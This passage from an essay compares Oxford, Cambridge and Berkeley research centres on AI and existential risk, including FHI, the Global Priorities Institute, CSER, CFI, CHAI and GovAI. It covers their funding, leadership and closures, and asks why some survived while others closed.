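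Much of the research is now about decisions that companies and governments have to make soon. In December 2025, for example, Luca Righetti used the results of biological tests on AI models to estimate the risk of terrorism. In one scenario, AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic in a given year might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. He estimated that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind.

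Eleven outside experts and forecasters reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain. Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses, but an official can see which guess matters most and dispute it.

Other projects in 2025 dealt with outside checks on companies' safety promises, the effect of AI on jobs, and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which was about the same as in the United States. For 2026, GovAI planned to add research on the military use of AI and on AI that automates AI research, open an office in Washington, and take about 100 fellows.

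GovAI could hardly have grown this fast under the faculty's hiring freeze. But it cannot award degrees, and it has no university to fall back on if donors lose interest. Its largest named supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. All three have close ties to effective altruism, so a change of opinion within that movement could affect them all at once.

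### Bostrom and the work that stayed at Oxford

Nick Bostrom also left the university. *Media resources and contact information*, a page on his website, describes him as the founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and mentions recent work on the ethics of digital minds, or computer systems that might have experiences. A forum post, *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative”*, dates the initiative's registration as a company to August 2023. Oxford cleared him over his 1996 email that same month, and FHI closed eight months later, so he or his colleagues were probably already preparing to leave. The company's registered director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute.

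Bostrom's new organisation seems to be small and has attracted far less attention than FHI did. It presumably suits him in some ways, since he no longer needs a faculty's permission to hire.

Ord stayed at Oxford as a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He continues to work with his former colleagues, and in 2025 GovAI published his paper on what happens to AI regulation when companies improve their models by using more computation to produce each answer, rather than by training them more. Many rules depend on the amount of computation used in training and could miss such improvements.

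### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 in the same faculty, was the closest thing to a controlled comparison with FHI. It had the same main funder but was much more conventional. Its philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and people from its training programme for economists went on to Stanford, Chicago and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Until it closed, its survival was good evidence that FHI could have survived by behaving more like an ordinary academic institute.

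The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. The notice on its website lists seven years of publications but gives no reason for the closure. According to the notice, interested researchers will continue parts of the work.

Money may have been part of the reason, but there is no clear sign of it. Open Philanthropy recommended another £2,395,000 for the institute's running costs after February 2023. Leadership may have been a problem too. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, handed over to the economist Eva Vivalt. Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, according to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, and so had another post to return to. The faculty may also have wanted the space and administrators for other work.

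The closure weakens the argument that FHI's strange ideas and broken rules set it apart, because an institute known for neither lasted only a little longer. No reason was given for the closure, so it does not show that Oxford was hostile to this kind of research.

### Why some centres survived

The table sets the four original centres beside the Global Priorities Institute and GovAI.

| Centre | Host | Teaching | Main source of money | Directors since 2020 | December 2026 |
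|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Scholarships, no degree of its own | Open Philanthropy | Bostrom | Closed in 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Training for economists, no degree | Open Philanthropy, among others | Greaves, Vivalt | Closed in 2025 |
| CSER | Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge | One master's degree | Several foundations and donors | Ó hÉigeartaigh (interim), Connelly and Amadae, among others | Open |
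| CFI | Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge | Two master's degrees | Leverhulme Trust until recently | Cave, later with Adams | Open |
| CHAI | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Doctoral students | Open Philanthropy | Russell | Open |
| GovAI | None since 2021 | Fellowships | Coefficient Giving and similar donors | Dafoe, then Garfinkel | Open |

CHAI depends on Russell about as much as FHI depended on Bostrom, and the two centres had the same funder. Dependence on one leader or one funder therefore does not distinguish the centres that survived from those that did not. Both dependencies made FHI more fragile, but a centre can evidently survive with them for at least ten years.

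The researchers' jobs are a better explanation. If all of CHAI's grants ended, Russell and his Berkeley colleagues would still be professors there and could supervise students. The university would have very little to close. Most of FHI's researchers were on short contracts and had no such protection.

Teaching gives the Cambridge centres some of the same protection. The best evidence is CSER's job advertisement, which tied the director's future to the new degree before anyone knew how the degree would do. Explanations given after a closure are weaker evidence, because people can choose whichever cause fits. But CSER had no degree of its own before October 2025, so teaching cannot explain how it survived until then. Its good relations with other parts of Cambridge and its habit of finding several small funders probably mattered more.

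Four centres are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent cases. CSER and CFI share a host, a founder and many staff, so any difference between Oxford and Cambridge might explain why both are still open. The Global Priorities Institute adds little evidence because it belonged to the same faculty as FHI. A better test would be a centre that taught a popular degree in a faculty that disliked the centre, or one that did no teaching in a faculty that wanted to keep it. None of the four quite fits either description.

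The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Anyone comparing the centres in spring 2025 would have counted the Global Priorities Institute among the survivors, and might have advised other centres to copy it. CFI and CHAI are still operating, but their long grants ended only recently, and CSER's first master's students arrived little more than a year ago.
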